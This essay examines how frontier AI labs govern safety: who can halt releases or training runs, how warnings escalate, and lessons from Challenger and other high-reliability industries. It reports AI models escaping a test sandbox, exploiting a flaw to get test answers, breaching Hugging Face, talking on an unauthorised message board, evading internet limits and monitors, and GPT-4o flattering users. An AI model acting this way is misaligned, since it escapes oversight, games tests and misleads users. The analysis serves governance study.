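Scott Sagan tested both theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), a history of accidents and close calls involving American nuclear weapons. During the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, which turned out to be a bear, and set off the sabotage alarm. Because of faulty wiring, the alarm sounded at an airfield in Wisconsin as the order for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. An officer stopped them by driving onto the runway flashing his lights. Sagan concluded that the evidence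 favoured Perrow, partly because the safeguards themselves had added complexity and created new ways to fail. The dispute is hard to settle because a supporter of Perrow can always say that a safe organisation has been lucky so far.

High-reliability organisations had several advantages that labs lack:

- Their leaders agreed that avoiding a disaster came before output. Air traffic controllers can keep aircraft on the ground, and no rival control tower will take the business.
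- Their operators understood the equipment. Reactors and jets changed slowly, whereas a lab may replace its main product several times a year and is still discovering what a model can do after training it.
- Staff practised for emergencies over and over, under people who had spent careers in the field. If Robinson is right about the backgrounds of his colleagues, OpenAI had hardly begun to hire such people.
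- Outside authorities could inspect them and order changes.

A lab could adopt some of this within a year, such as drills, experienced safety managers and a junior employee's right to halt a test. Understanding the technology will take longer, and a lab cannot hire outsiders to supply that understanding. Neither school had to consider a system that can search for gaps in the barriers around it. The faults at Three Mile Island combined by accident, but when OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment in July 2026, they found a previously unknown flaw and used it to get answers to the test they were taking, as Fortune (2026) reported. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* that OpenAI wrongly treats its problem as mostly prosaic. If he is right, barriers that would contain an ordinary malfunction may not contain such a system.

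### Drift, Challenger and the price of stopping

Even an organisation with good controls may gradually stop using them. The Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen explained how in *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997). He pictured daily work as a point moving within three boundaries. The company goes bankrupt if the point crosses the first, the staff have more work than they can bear if it crosses the second, and the work becomes unsafe if it crosses the third. Managers try to avoid bankruptcy by asking for lower costs and faster results, and workers try to avoid overload by finding easier ways to do the job. Both pressures tend to move the point towards the safety boundary, so the organisation drifts towards it without anyone deciding to take more risk.

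The safety boundary is also the hardest to see. Accountants report every quarter how close the company is to losing money, and tired staff complain. But in a system with several layers of protection, someone can skip one check and nothing goes wrong, because the other layers still work. The shortcut looks harmless and becomes routine. Another team skips a different check for equally good reasons. Rasmussen thought that campaigns urging people to take more care would have little lasting effect. He recommended making the boundary visible and teaching people to recognise when they were near it.

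The loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in January 1986 is the best-documented case of such a drift. The sociologist Diane Vaughan reconstructed it in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). Each joint in the shuttle's booster rockets had two rubber rings, a primary and a backup, to keep hot gas from escaping. On the second shuttle flight, in 1981, gas eroded a primary ring, which the designers had not expected. Engineers at NASA and at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, investigated, calculated that the ring could lose considerably more material and still seal, and judged the risk acceptable. Similar damage on later flights no longer surprised them. When the damage got worse, they did more analysis and accepted more of it.

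In January 1985, after the coldest launch until then, engineers found that hot gas had blown past a primary ring. The joint had been at 53°F (12°C). That summer NASA imposed a formal launch constraint because of the joints, and its booster manager then waived it for one flight after another.

On the evening of 27 January 1986, the forecast for the next morning's shuttle launch was far colder than the conditions at any previous launch. Thiokol's engineers told NASA on a conference call that the shuttle should not launch below 53°F. NASA's managers challenged this limit because the engineers could not prove it and gas had also leaked on a flight at 75°F. Thiokol's staff then conferred in private for about half an hour, and the engineers repeated their objections. A senior executive told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and four managers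 agreed among themselves to recommend a launch. The NASA managers on the call did not tell the officials who had the final say that there had been a dispute. *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after take-off the next morning, and all seven people on board died.

The engineers might have won the argument with the figures available that night, but their charts left out the flights without damage. The presidential commission that investigated the accident included those flights and found ring damage on all four flights with a joint temperature of 63°F or below, compared with three of the 20 warmer ones.

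Vaughan found that the managers had mostly followed the rules, including the rules for granting waivers, although she had expected to find that they knowingly broke them to protect a schedule. She used the term "normalisation of deviance" for the process by which a group, through a series of small and reasonable decisions, comes to accept what it would once have treated as a warning. Contractors normally had to show that a launch was safe, but by the evening before the launch Thiokol's engineers had to show that it was unsafe.

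There is evidence of pressure at the labs to launch on time. Futurism cites a 2024 *Washington Post* report in which a person familiar with the GPT-4o launch said the celebration was planned before anyone knew whether the model was safe to release. OpenAI denied cutting corners. In 2026, executives told two employees who had asked for closer monitoring of tests that the work had to go ahead quickly for the models to come out on time, according to *New York Times* reporting reproduced in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026).

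It is harder to say whether deviance had become normal at OpenAI. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces events back to a message board that its agents had been using to communicate without authorisation before the breach. Mowshowitz says training had gone on for months in the meantime. But Vaughan's engineers had seen the damaged rings and explained them away, and it is unclear whether OpenAI's staff had seen the messages. If they had not, or had not understood them, the company failed because it did not know what was happening, and better monitoring might have fixed that. If they had seen the messages and grown used to them, better monitoring would not have helped, because they would have grown used to what it showed as well.

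One objection is that growth also raises the cost of failure. Managers who care only about the company's money should stop a launch when *p* × *s* × *L* is greater than *D*, where *p* is the chance of an accident if they go ahead, *L* is the total harm it would do, *s* is the share of that harm the company would have to pay for, and *D* is the cost of delay. Suppose a delay costs $50 million and the launch has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing an accident that does $100 billion of harm. A company liable for all of that harm faces an expected loss of $100 million and should wait. If it is liable for only a tenth, its expected loss is $10 million and it will launch.

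Customers and investors raise *D*, but a larger company also has more to lose from lawsuits and departing customers, so theory alone cannot establish whether growth weakens control on balance. In practice, OpenAI has sometimes accepted delay. In August 2026 it postponed its Astra model while it strengthened its security, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. At the start of October it shelved an Astra launch after the model failed the company's own safety tests, according to Constantin. Both decisions came after a public scandal had made the consequences of failure unusually easy to see. The premise is sound as a claim about pressure, but it does not imply that a lab will always give in to that pressure.

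### Do formal controls arrive late?

The labs have a good answer to the charge that their rules came too late. Few industries have written rules so long before a hazard existed. Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework that December. The OpenAI document already described a Critical level of danger, which, by the company's own account, none of its models reached until September 2026, almost three years later.

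*The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that when the models escaped from their test environment in July 2026, OpenAI's employees did not know for several days. OpenAI wrote only after the escape that it needed stronger "cyber protections during evaluation time, and monitoring during internal testing", in a passage that Scientific American quotes. Control Room, the system for halting a model's output, followed in November. The case fits COSO's distinction between a control that is present and one that is functioning.

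A rule can be useless if the company has not yet built the means to tell when it applies. AI safety experts told Fortune that the models involved in the July breach may already have crossed into the category for which OpenAI's policy required a pause in development. If they were right, OpenAI had the correct rule but did not know it was time to apply it.

Some delay in adopting formal controls is sensible, because procedures that managers write before they understand an activity may control the wrong thing. In a 2007 paper on 78 young start-ups, Antonio Davila and George Foster found that companies adopt formal management control systems gradually, beginning with financial planning, and that those with more such systems also tended to grow faster. Waiting is risky when the company is changing quickly, and Anthropic's revenue multiplied by 14 in a year. If a control takes a year to build and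 the activity doubles every six months, the finished control will have to cover four times the activity its designers had in mind.

### What engineering adds

Many engineers would reply that growth strengthens control, because in their experience nobody reviews research code, while people monitor mature services day and night.

Change management means that every change to a system has an author, a reviewer and a record, is released to a few users or machines first, and can be reversed. Under an on-call rota, a named engineer must answer an alarm within minutes at any hour. Both would have helped the researchers who were asleep during the 2019 run. A reviewer might have spotted the reversed sign, and an on-call engineer could have stopped the run when the raters complained.

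Google's engineers also have a method for resisting production pressure, which Betsy Beyer, Chris Jones and colleagues describe in *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016). A team first agrees on how reliable its service must be. If the target is 99.9% over 30 days, the service may fail for 0.1% of that time, or about 43 minutes, which is called its error budget. The team can launch new features until failures use up the budget, and then launches stop until the service is reliable again. Because managers agree to the rule in advance, nobody has to win an argument just before a launch, as Thiokol's engineers had to.

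Some evidence suggests that speed and control can go together. *Accelerate* (2018), by Nicole Forsgren, Jez Humble and Gene Kim, draws on four years of surveys of people who build and run software. Teams that released changes more often also had fewer failed changes and recovered from failures sooner. Teams that needed approval from an outside manager or board were slower, and their changes failed just as often. Small, frequent changes are easier to check and reverse than large, rare ones. On this evidence, critics who want a committee to approve every change at a lab may be proposing the wrong remedy.

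Paying customers also demand control. A bank that buys access to a model will want to know who can read its data and what happens when the service fails, and it may ask for an independent auditor's report. Few people demanded this of a research group that published papers.

These practices have limits, though. The surveys behind *Accelerate* counted a change as a failure if it degraded a service and needed repair. An error budget works because a few minutes of downtime do little harm, whereas no rate of model-weight theft is acceptable. Customers ask mostly about the product they are buying, so a lab can give a bank excellent assurance about the bank's own data while containing its unreleased models poorly. Engineering discipline is strongest for faults that are common, visible and reversible, so it covers much of a lab's daily work but misses much of what its critics fear.

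### The debate over trial and error

OpenAI defends iterative deployment on the grounds that it is hard to foresee how people will use a model. Releasing models in stages, it argues, lets the company learn from small failures before it builds anything more powerful, and gives the public time to adapt. In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o made the model flatter its users and encourage their worst impulses. Users noticed within days, and OpenAI withdrew the update. Release had therefore exposed a fault that OpenAI's tests had missed, and the company fixed it with limited harm. But critics can cite the episode too, because OpenAI had released the update even though some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off.

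People who accept the method still disagree about how much caution it requires. In 2019 OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages over nine months, starting with the smallest version, because it worried about misuse. When the company later attributed that caution to outdated thinking, its former policy lead Miles Brundage accused it of rewriting history (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*). Brundage saw the staged release as an early example of iterative deployment. He feared that OpenAI now wanted overwhelming evidence of imminent danger before holding anything back, which is the burden of proof that Thiokol's engineers faced.

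Robinson's more basic objection is that learning from failure works only while the failures are survivable. He cited Paul Christiano, a co-author of the 2019 paper on human ratings who had joined OpenAI's board a few weeks earlier. Christiano had warned that rapid growth in AI capabilities posed a real risk of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near future. According to 凤凰网, Robinson argued that if Christiano was right, a lab would have to get things nearly right the first time. La Porte and Paula Consolini had made the same point in 1991 about carriers and control towers, which learn by trial and error in small matters but cannot do so where the first error may leave no chance to try again.

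The July breach shows that the case for iterative deployment has a gap even if catastrophe is set aside. The breach happened during an internal test, and releasing products in careful steps does not limit such accidents. According to 凤凰网, Robinson pointed out that even after OpenAI tightened its safeguards in response, a model in training got around its limits on internet access, and the monitoring system alerted staff but failed to shut the model down as designed.

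Robinson's proposal has a weakness too, because it asks AI companies to become as safe as nuclear plants and airlines without the accidents those industries learned from. Nuclear engineers can plan in layers because they know what a reactor core does when it overheats, and they learned part of that from Three Mile Island. Airlines became safe by investigating crashes. AI companies would have to reach that standard with systems that nobody understands nearly as well as a reactor. Robinson seems to be aware of this, since he also wants a new science of alignment before anyone builds much more capable models. That amounts to a long pause in capability development, which is a much larger request than hiring nuclear safety managers.

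OpenAI replied to the essay that it does not let its models become more capable than it can safely manage. The Express Tribune quoted a spokesperson as saying, "We pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down." According to Constantin, the company also told Bloomberg that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving live monitoring. The August and October delays support the claim that OpenAI slows down when it needs to. But it can do so only if it recognizes the need in time, and in July its staff did not know for several days.

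### What remains of the argument

The claim that small labs had good informal control does not hold up, though their mistakes did less harm. The claim that informal methods fail at scale does hold up, but aircraft carriers show that a large organisation can replace those methods with something better even when its crew constantly changes. Pressure not to stop is well documented, but error budgets and the damage a scandal would do can create pressure to stop. Written policies often came early, while formal controls that had to work in practice have lagged.

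The conclusion still follows with those changes, and OpenAI in July 2026 is a clear example of a company that could do more than it could supervise. There is less evidence about other labs. Anthropic disclosed an incident of its own that summer and said the whole industry needed to improve its security, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer.

Commercial aviation is evidence against the stronger claim, that control is lost for good, because control in that industry improved greatly as it grew. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra calculated in 2024 that a passenger boarding a commercial flight between 1968 and 1977 had about a 1 in 350,000 chance of dying. Between 2018 and 2022, when there were far more flights, the chance was about 1 in 13.7 million. Aviation had the advantage that a crash destroyed one aircraft and left investigators with the wreckage and years to fix the rest of the fleet.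 A lab that replaces its models every few months has much less time to apply what it learns.

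## Who can stop a release or a training run

OpenAI replied to Robinson's essay that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down, but it didn't say who gives the order. Part of the answer is in its policies, court testimony and its own accounts of particular launches. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all have some form of internal review, in which people assess a release or training run before it goes ahead and can recommend against it or block it.

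### Advice, approval and veto

When reviewers can only advise, the manager must hear them but may go ahead anyway. Under an approval rule, nobody may release the model until the reviewers say yes. Under a veto rule, the release goes ahead unless they say no. These two rules have opposite effects when reviewers are busy or badly informed. For example, if nobody has looked at the model by launch day, an approval rule blocks the release, while a veto rule allows it.

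Medical research has strict rules about who can stop a study. Most federally funded research on people in the United States needs the approval of an institutional review board. A university's managers can block a study that the board has approved, but they cannot overrule a rejection.

Independent review requires four conditions:

- Access to the facts. Reviewers have to know that a launch is planned, and they need the test results themselves as well as the launching team's summary.
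- Enough time. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving some testers only days to examine new models, where testers of GPT-4 had had months. OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient.
- Power to stop. If managers can overrule the reviewers at no cost to themselves, the review depends on the managers' goodwill.
- Protection from those who want to ship. The people whose launch is under review should not choose the reviewers, set their pay or decide on their promotion. After the space shuttle *Columbia* broke up in 2003, investigators recommended that NASA create an engineering authority to decide on every waiver of a technical requirement. It would get its money from headquarters and have no responsibility for schedule or cost.

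### The route through OpenAI

OpenAI last published a new version of its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. The rewrite that the company announced in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), had not appeared on OpenAI's *Safety* news page by 9 November. The framework deals only with severe harm, which for OpenAI means thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. A release decision takes the following route:

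1. Staff run automated tests on the model and write up the results in a Capabilities Report. This applies to every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release, and to any agent that substantially advances the frontier, even if only employees will use it.
2. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of senior staff, decides whether the model has crossed a High or Critical threshold. If the automated results leave doubt, it can ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or tests by outside experts.
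3. For a model that has crossed a threshold, staff write a Safeguards Report. It lists the ways in which the model could cause severe harm, the protection against each, and the risk that remains.
4. The group recommends release, asks for more evidence that the safeguards work, or proposes stricter conditions.
5. The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision and may accept the remaining risk.
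6. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

The route is designed for releases. It applies to a training run only if forecasts suggest that the model could pose a severe risk before release, in which case OpenAI picks a checkpoint (a version saved partway through training) to test.

The Safety Advisory Group advises senior management, which appoints its members and chair for one-year terms that it may renew. Management can also decide without the group, and the framework states that the group has no power to "filibuster". Under the framework, members should also try to keep their recommendations as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible". On paper, the group has good access to the facts but little power or protection.

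There are reasons to let the chief executive decide without consulting the group. A committee whose members take the blame for a bad release but get no credit for a good one may block too much, and an emergency may require a stop before any committee can meet. But the same rule also lets him release a model without consulting the group. OpenAI could keep his power to stop a model alone by adopting the medical rule, under which managers can refuse by themselves but need the reviewers' agreement to approve.

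The Safety and Security Committee has more power than the framework suggests, because the framework predates OpenAI's restructuring of October 2025. The committee now belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, and it can require safeguards, including halting a release. Aguilar and Bracy (2026), who lead groups in a coalition critical of the restructuring, write in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI’s corporate switch from nonprofit status* that the Foundation also holds a special class of stock that gives it almost complete control over who sits on the company's board. They point out that the company's articles give the Foundation sole authority over "safety and security decisions" without defining the term. The committee oversees development and deployment, but outsiders can't tell whether a large training run needs its consent.

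The committee has used its powers. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman that it had twice formally requested that a model be delayed, and that its requests for more information had caused other delays. He said that nobody had pushed back. Not For Private Gain, which quotes the testimony, notes that the public does not know when or why the committee stepped in. The two formal delays are still better evidence that the committee can hold back a model than any policy document.

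The same group doubts that the committee can do this reliably. The committee's members are part-time directors, and there is no public sign that they have their own staff to check what the company tells them. In September 2026 Kolter was the only member of the Foundation's board who did not also sit on the company's board, so the Foundation's other directors were supervising a company they helped direct. The agreements with the attorneys general required a second such director within a year of the restructuring, and OpenAI had not yet named one. Two people who recently joined both boards run businesses that are prominent OpenAI customers.

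### The route through Anthropic

Anthropic has more than once changed its procedure for stopping a release or a training run. Under version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in force until February 2026, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided together whether a model had crossed a threshold and whether its safeguards were good enough. The policy implied that the company would pause if it could not put the required safeguards in place in time.

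Version 3.0 removed that implied promise. Williams and Freund set out the company's reasoning in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. If one lab stops while its rivals continue, the less careful labs take the lead and the world is no safer. The old policy also gave Anthropic a motive not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because the admission could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. The promise had always been weaker than it looked, because a footnote allowed the company to relax its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent ones.

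The new policy relies on Risk Reports, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. Each report assesses the overall risk from the company's public models and those internal models that pose significant extra risk, and explains why the company decided to go ahead. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which reached version 3.4 on 8 July, keeps these reports and covers external review separately.

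The Responsible Scaling Officer oversees compliance with the policy, and staff can report suspected violations anonymously. Jared Kaplan took over the post from Sam McCandlish in 2024, according to *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*. Both are co-founders. Unlike most compliance officers, a founder can speak to the chief executive as an equal, but also has a large personal stake in the company's success.

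A release does not ordinarily need a board vote, though Williams and Freund suggested in their review of version 3.0 that Anthropic require one for models above a certain level of capability. The board must give its approval when the case for going ahead rests partly on marginal risk, meaning the danger a model adds to what rivals' models already pose. In that case, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial interest in the company, must also approve the Risk Report. This is a sensible place for an approval rule, because a company under commercial pressure will find it easy to believe the argument that its competitors are doing it anyway.

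According to Anthropic (2026), the Trust gained more powers in April 2026. The Trust can now request an external review of a Risk Report and must approve the choice of reviewers, and the company must brief it regularly. An update earlier that month clarified that Anthropic can still pause development whenever it thinks fit, but the policy no longer specifies when it must. Mowshowitz reads the company's prospectus as a statement that Anthropic will not slow down on its own, and that the whole industry would have to slow down together.

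Williams and Freund initially disliked the change but came to see it as an improvement on balance, because an honest policy is better than a promise the company would not keep. They still thought it made the company more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A report that admits to high risk and then justifies going ahead is easier to overlook than a pause.

### Who can overrule whom at Anthropic

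Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains who holds power above the managers. The company has divided its votes among several classes of stock:

| Class | Holder | Voting power |
|---|---|---|
| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the other directors |
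| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Votes on certain limited matters only |
| A | Investors, including the public | One vote per share |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | No votes, except where the law requires them |

The founders therefore outvote all other stockholders on ordinary questions, but the Trust, which has no vote on those questions, chooses most of the board. When Anthropic first described the Trust in 2023, it said that a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Mowshowitz reads the S-1 to mean that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, and that the Trust will run the company only once enough founders have left.

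The Trust's main power is to choose and replace directors. If the directors it chose wanted to stop a launch, they could order the chief executive to stop it or dismiss him. If they didn't, trustees who wanted to stop it would have to replace them first, which could easily take longer than the launch. The Trust is also limited by its members' expertise. According to Anthropic, the Trust's newest member is Ben Bernanke, who led the US central bank through the 2008 financial crisis. He knows a great deal about supervising institutions in a panic but would need help judging whether a model's test results are sound. Mowshowitz calls the Trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

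Anthropic's directors also have a looser legal duty than OpenAI's, who may consider only the mission when deciding on safety. Anthropic's directors must balance stockholders' financial interests against the company's stated public purpose and the interests of the people it affects, so they could lawfully treat the cost of a delay as a reason against it.

### Google DeepMind's councils

Google DeepMind has published less about its reviewers. Its Responsibility and Safety Council, chaired by senior managers, reviews projects against Google's AI principles. An AGI Safety Council led by co-founder Shane Legg considers the risks of the most powerful systems. Under the February 2025 version of the lab's Frontier Safety Framework, staff draw up a response plan when a model comes close to a Critical Capability Level. One or more of these councils, or a compliance council at Google, then approves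 the plan. The September 2025 version extended reviews of the safety argument from external launches to some large-scale internal uses. All of these bodies are part of Google, and no foundation or trust oversees them. There is no well-documented case of one of them refusing a launch, so it is hard to judge how they behave under pressure.

### Two releases that review did not stop

OpenAI and Microsoft once had a joint Deployment Safety Board that was supposed to approve releases of their most capable models. In 2022 Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on users of its Bing search engine in India without the safety board's approval. Keach Hagey reports in *The Optimist* (2025), a biography of Sam Altman, that OpenAI's independent directors learned of the test only because an employee stopped one of them in a hallway, just after a six-hour board meeting at which nobody had mentioned it.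 Microsoft at first told the *New York Times* that the tests had not used GPT-4, but later acknowledged that they had and that the safety board had not reviewed them beforehand.

The board had a right of approval, the strongest power a reviewer can have, but this did not stop the test, because Microsoft's engineers could launch it without approval. The rule would have been much harder to skip if the deployment system could not start a model until someone had recorded an approval.

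Reviewers knew about the launch of the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which made the model sycophantic (prone to flattery). OpenAI explained what had gone wrong a week later, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. The company had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. That change and several others each looked helpful separately, but together they weakened the main reward that had kept flattery in check.

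OpenAI then tested the update. The model did well on standard sets of questions, and users seemed to like it in an A/B test, which gives some users the new version and compares their reactions with everyone else's. Experienced testers also talked to the model at length, and some of them felt that its behaviour was slightly off. No test measured sycophancy, although staff had been discussing it as a risk for some time. Managers decided to release the update because of the good test results, despite the testers' concerns, and OpenAI later called this the wrong decision.

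The numbers were less informative than they looked, because people often enjoy flattery, at least at first, and a test of whether users like a model will tend to favour one that flatters them. The thumbs-up reward that had helped to cause the problem had the same weakness as the A/B test, and running the test for longer might have produced even more convincing support for the wrong choice. Only the testers had evidence that did not depend on users' approval, but they could not express it as a score.

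The Safety Advisory Group had little reason to intervene. OpenAI had issued its current framework ten days earlier, and flattery falls well below its threshold for severe harm. That revision also moved the risk of AI persuasion out of the framework and into other policies. This left the ordinary launch process to address the harm to lonely or unstable users, and testers could only advise in that process.

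OpenAI changed that process afterwards. It promised to treat behavioural problems, such as deception or an unreliable personality, as reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence is a matter of judgement and the A/B tests look good. It reportedly shelved the Astra launch in October 2026, but that only partly tests the promise, because the model had failed the company's safety tests. The promise would be harder to keep if a model passed those tests and the testers were still uneasy.

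### The dispute over the Critical threshold

If a review depends on thresholds, someone must also decide when a model has crossed one. Critics thought the models behind the July 2026 attack had already reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. Under the framework, OpenAI must halt further development at that level until it has specified adequate safeguards.

A model can reach the level by finding and exploiting unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or by planning and carrying out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…*, quotes Tyler Johnson of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, who thought that on a plain reading the models had reached the level but conceded that the wording is open to dispute, since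 nobody had shown that the models could exploit the most severe kinds of flaw. The critics have a better case under the second description, which does not mention severity, although OpenAI could still dispute whether the target was well protected or the attack new.

At first OpenAI did not answer the question. It told Nolan that a review was under way, with oversight from the Safety and Security Committee. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026), published on 7 August, says that the company had assessed its previous models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High and not Critical. It adds that OpenAI could no longer rule out Critical for Astra, but that Astra had played no part in the attack. This answer covers GPT-5.6 Sol, but the attack also involved a more capable, unreleased model that the post does not name. OpenAI also did not explain why the attack itself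 fell short of the definition.

OpenAI had faced a similar complaint in February, when GPT-5.3-Codex became its first model to reach the High level in cybersecurity. Critics said that the framework required protection against the model's own misbehaviour before employees used it on a large scale. OpenAI replied that the requirement applied only "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work unsupervised for long periods, which the model had not shown. In the framework, that phrase appears in a description of the risk, and the requirement beside it has no such condition. OpenAI may have meant the condition to apply to both, but it should expect people to doubt its interpretation because it wrote the rule and gains from the lenient reading.

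Anthropic has had trouble with thresholds too. In February 2026 it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached one of its thresholds at the time, the ability to do the work of an entry-level researcher. The company admitted that this ability was becoming hard to rule out and that its judgement was more subjective than it would have liked. It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model. Two weeks later it replaced that threshold with a higher one in version 3.0 of its policy. The change may well have been reasonable, but a limit is a weak control if the company can move it as a model approaches it without anyone else's agreement.

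### The training pause of August 2026

OpenAI's decisions that August are the best evidence that a frontier lab can stop a training run. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for doing them well. The pause covered the latest models the company meant to release, and its largest planned run was still on hold.

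| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| July, straight after the attack | Stopped research jobs in which a frontier model could run code or use tools with internet access |
| 7 August | Paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules |
| 18 August | Disclosed the two-week pause, with the largest run still on hold |
| 28 August | Restarted the large run |
| 1 September | Declared that Astra had reached the Critical level |
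| 3 September | Released Astra |

OpenAI says the stops delayed its frontier research, and engineers had to check jobs one by one before allowing them to resume. They gave priority to safety research when moving work to the new, more secure systems. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company had never before paused parts of its development over safety concerns. Someone at OpenAI therefore had the authority to stop expensive work and was willing to use it.

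The evidence has limits. The pause was partial, since smaller training runs and product work continued. It also followed an embarrassing public failure, when refusing to slow down would itself have hurt the company. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to that failure, but in September it wrote that it had paused the training after the incident to harden its systems. OpenAI has not said who made the decision. If Altman or another executive ordered the pause, it shows little about what the Safety Advisory Group or the board's committee could do against an executive's wishes.

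Whether OpenAI followed its own framework is also debatable. In 2025 the company wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level, but it did not do so. Not For Private Gain argues that OpenAI improvised safeguards for Astra that should already have existed. OpenAI can answer that the framework calls for a halt only until the company has specified suitable safeguards, which it did during August. But the framework lets OpenAI's management, which wants to resume, decide when the safeguards are good enough.

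The August changes gave people much lower in the organization some power to stop a run. If the monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This puts the burden of proof on people who want the run to continue, whereas the testers of GPT-4o had to persuade managers that something was wrong.

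The rule can work only as well as the monitoring does. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with Astra, reports that the model could sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers told it to. It also reports that Astra was less likely than its predecessor to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning, but less likely to break safety rules as well. OpenAI now requires Astra and similar models to pass an alignment test before employees may use them, so one of the checks happens at the start of internal deployment instead of just before release.

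### A separate safety team, or safety staff in every team

The reviewers in all these cases depend on other employees to test models and write reports. At OpenAI, the Preparedness team used to do much of that work. The *Financial Times* reported that the company had broken up the team. OpenAI denies this, and the newspaper has not withdrawn its report. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) includes both accounts.

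The two accounts differ less than they seem to, since both describe separate senior leads for areas such as cybersecurity and biological risk. OpenAI says they all report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. Dylan Scandinaro, the former head of the Preparedness team, had joined from Anthropic only in February and now works on the risks of AI that improves itself. OpenAI may still have a group it calls Preparedness, but responsibility for the work has moved. The change did not break the Preparedness Framework, which assigns its duties to the Safety Advisory Group and senior managers and does not give the team a role by name.

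Safety specialists who work among the engineers hear about a change while it is still easy to alter, and they understand the system well enough to notice when a test does not check what matters. TNW adds that a central team can end up collecting warnings that nobody acts on. This is consistent with the record of OpenAI's separate team, which existed throughout the months when the company's models were getting around their restrictions. The company slowed Astra only after the team's reported break-up. But the order of events does not prove much either way, since the team's earlier work may have made the August decision possible.

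A separate team can consider all the risks together, which matters because they interact. OpenAI's framework warns that a model able to bypass sandboxes and monitoring could undermine the company's ability to track every other risk. A specialist in biological weapons may rely on that monitoring without knowing that a colleague in cybersecurity has begun to doubt it. A separate team is also easier to hold to account, because everyone knows whose job it was to object. Its members can object without harming their own project, whereas an embedded specialist who delays a launch holds up the colleagues she works with every day and perhaps the manager who decides on her promotion.

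Labs can use different arrangements for different tasks. The people who build safeguards should work beside the engineers because they need constant access to the system, but whoever judges whether those safeguards are good enough should report to someone who isn't responsible for a launch. OpenAI has not explained how it divides these tasks under the new arrangement. If the same subject leads build the safeguards and write the reports on them, Jain is the first person outside the project who can question their work, and she would have to do it for every subject at once.

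## How a warning reaches someone who can act

An executive can halt a training run, and a head of safety can question a launch, only if somebody tells them that something is wrong. Passing on such a warning, or escalation, works as a chain of five links:

1. Noticing: a person or a monitoring program picks up a sign of trouble.
2. Recognising: somebody works out what the sign means and how serious it could be.
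3. Knowing whom to tell: that person knows which colleague or team ought to hear about it.
4. Reaching authority: the warning gets, with its meaning intact, to someone who holds the decision right.
5. Acting in time: that person stops or changes the activity before the harm happens.

A warning fails if any one of the five links breaks. If each link holds 90% of the time, independently of the others, the whole chain holds about 59% of the time (0.9⁵). With a second, independent route that is equally reliable, the warning would get through about 83% of the time, which is a good reason to give staff more than one way to report a problem.

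A company can install excellent monitors and still fail because the alerts go to people who can't interpret them or have no power to stop anything. An engineer who tells the on-call security team about a misbehaving model is escalating, and in a healthy company she takes no personal risk. Whistleblowing begins when escalation has failed, or an employee expects it to fail, and she takes her warning outside the normal lines of reporting, for example to a regulator or a journalist.

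### The warnings before the Hugging Face breach

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing left their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), published on 26 August, describes three earlier occasions when staff had some of the relevant information.

The first warning came around 26 May, more than six weeks before the break-in. An internal team saw an agent using a message board that agents had improvised during training, and saw agents reaching the internet where the rules forbade it. OpenAI has not said which team this was or whether it reported what it saw. Most likely, the team did not know whom to tell. Forbidden internet access is hard to mistake for normal behaviour, yet the leaders of incident response still did not know about the message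 board in early July. The team may instead have told a manager who took the matter no further.

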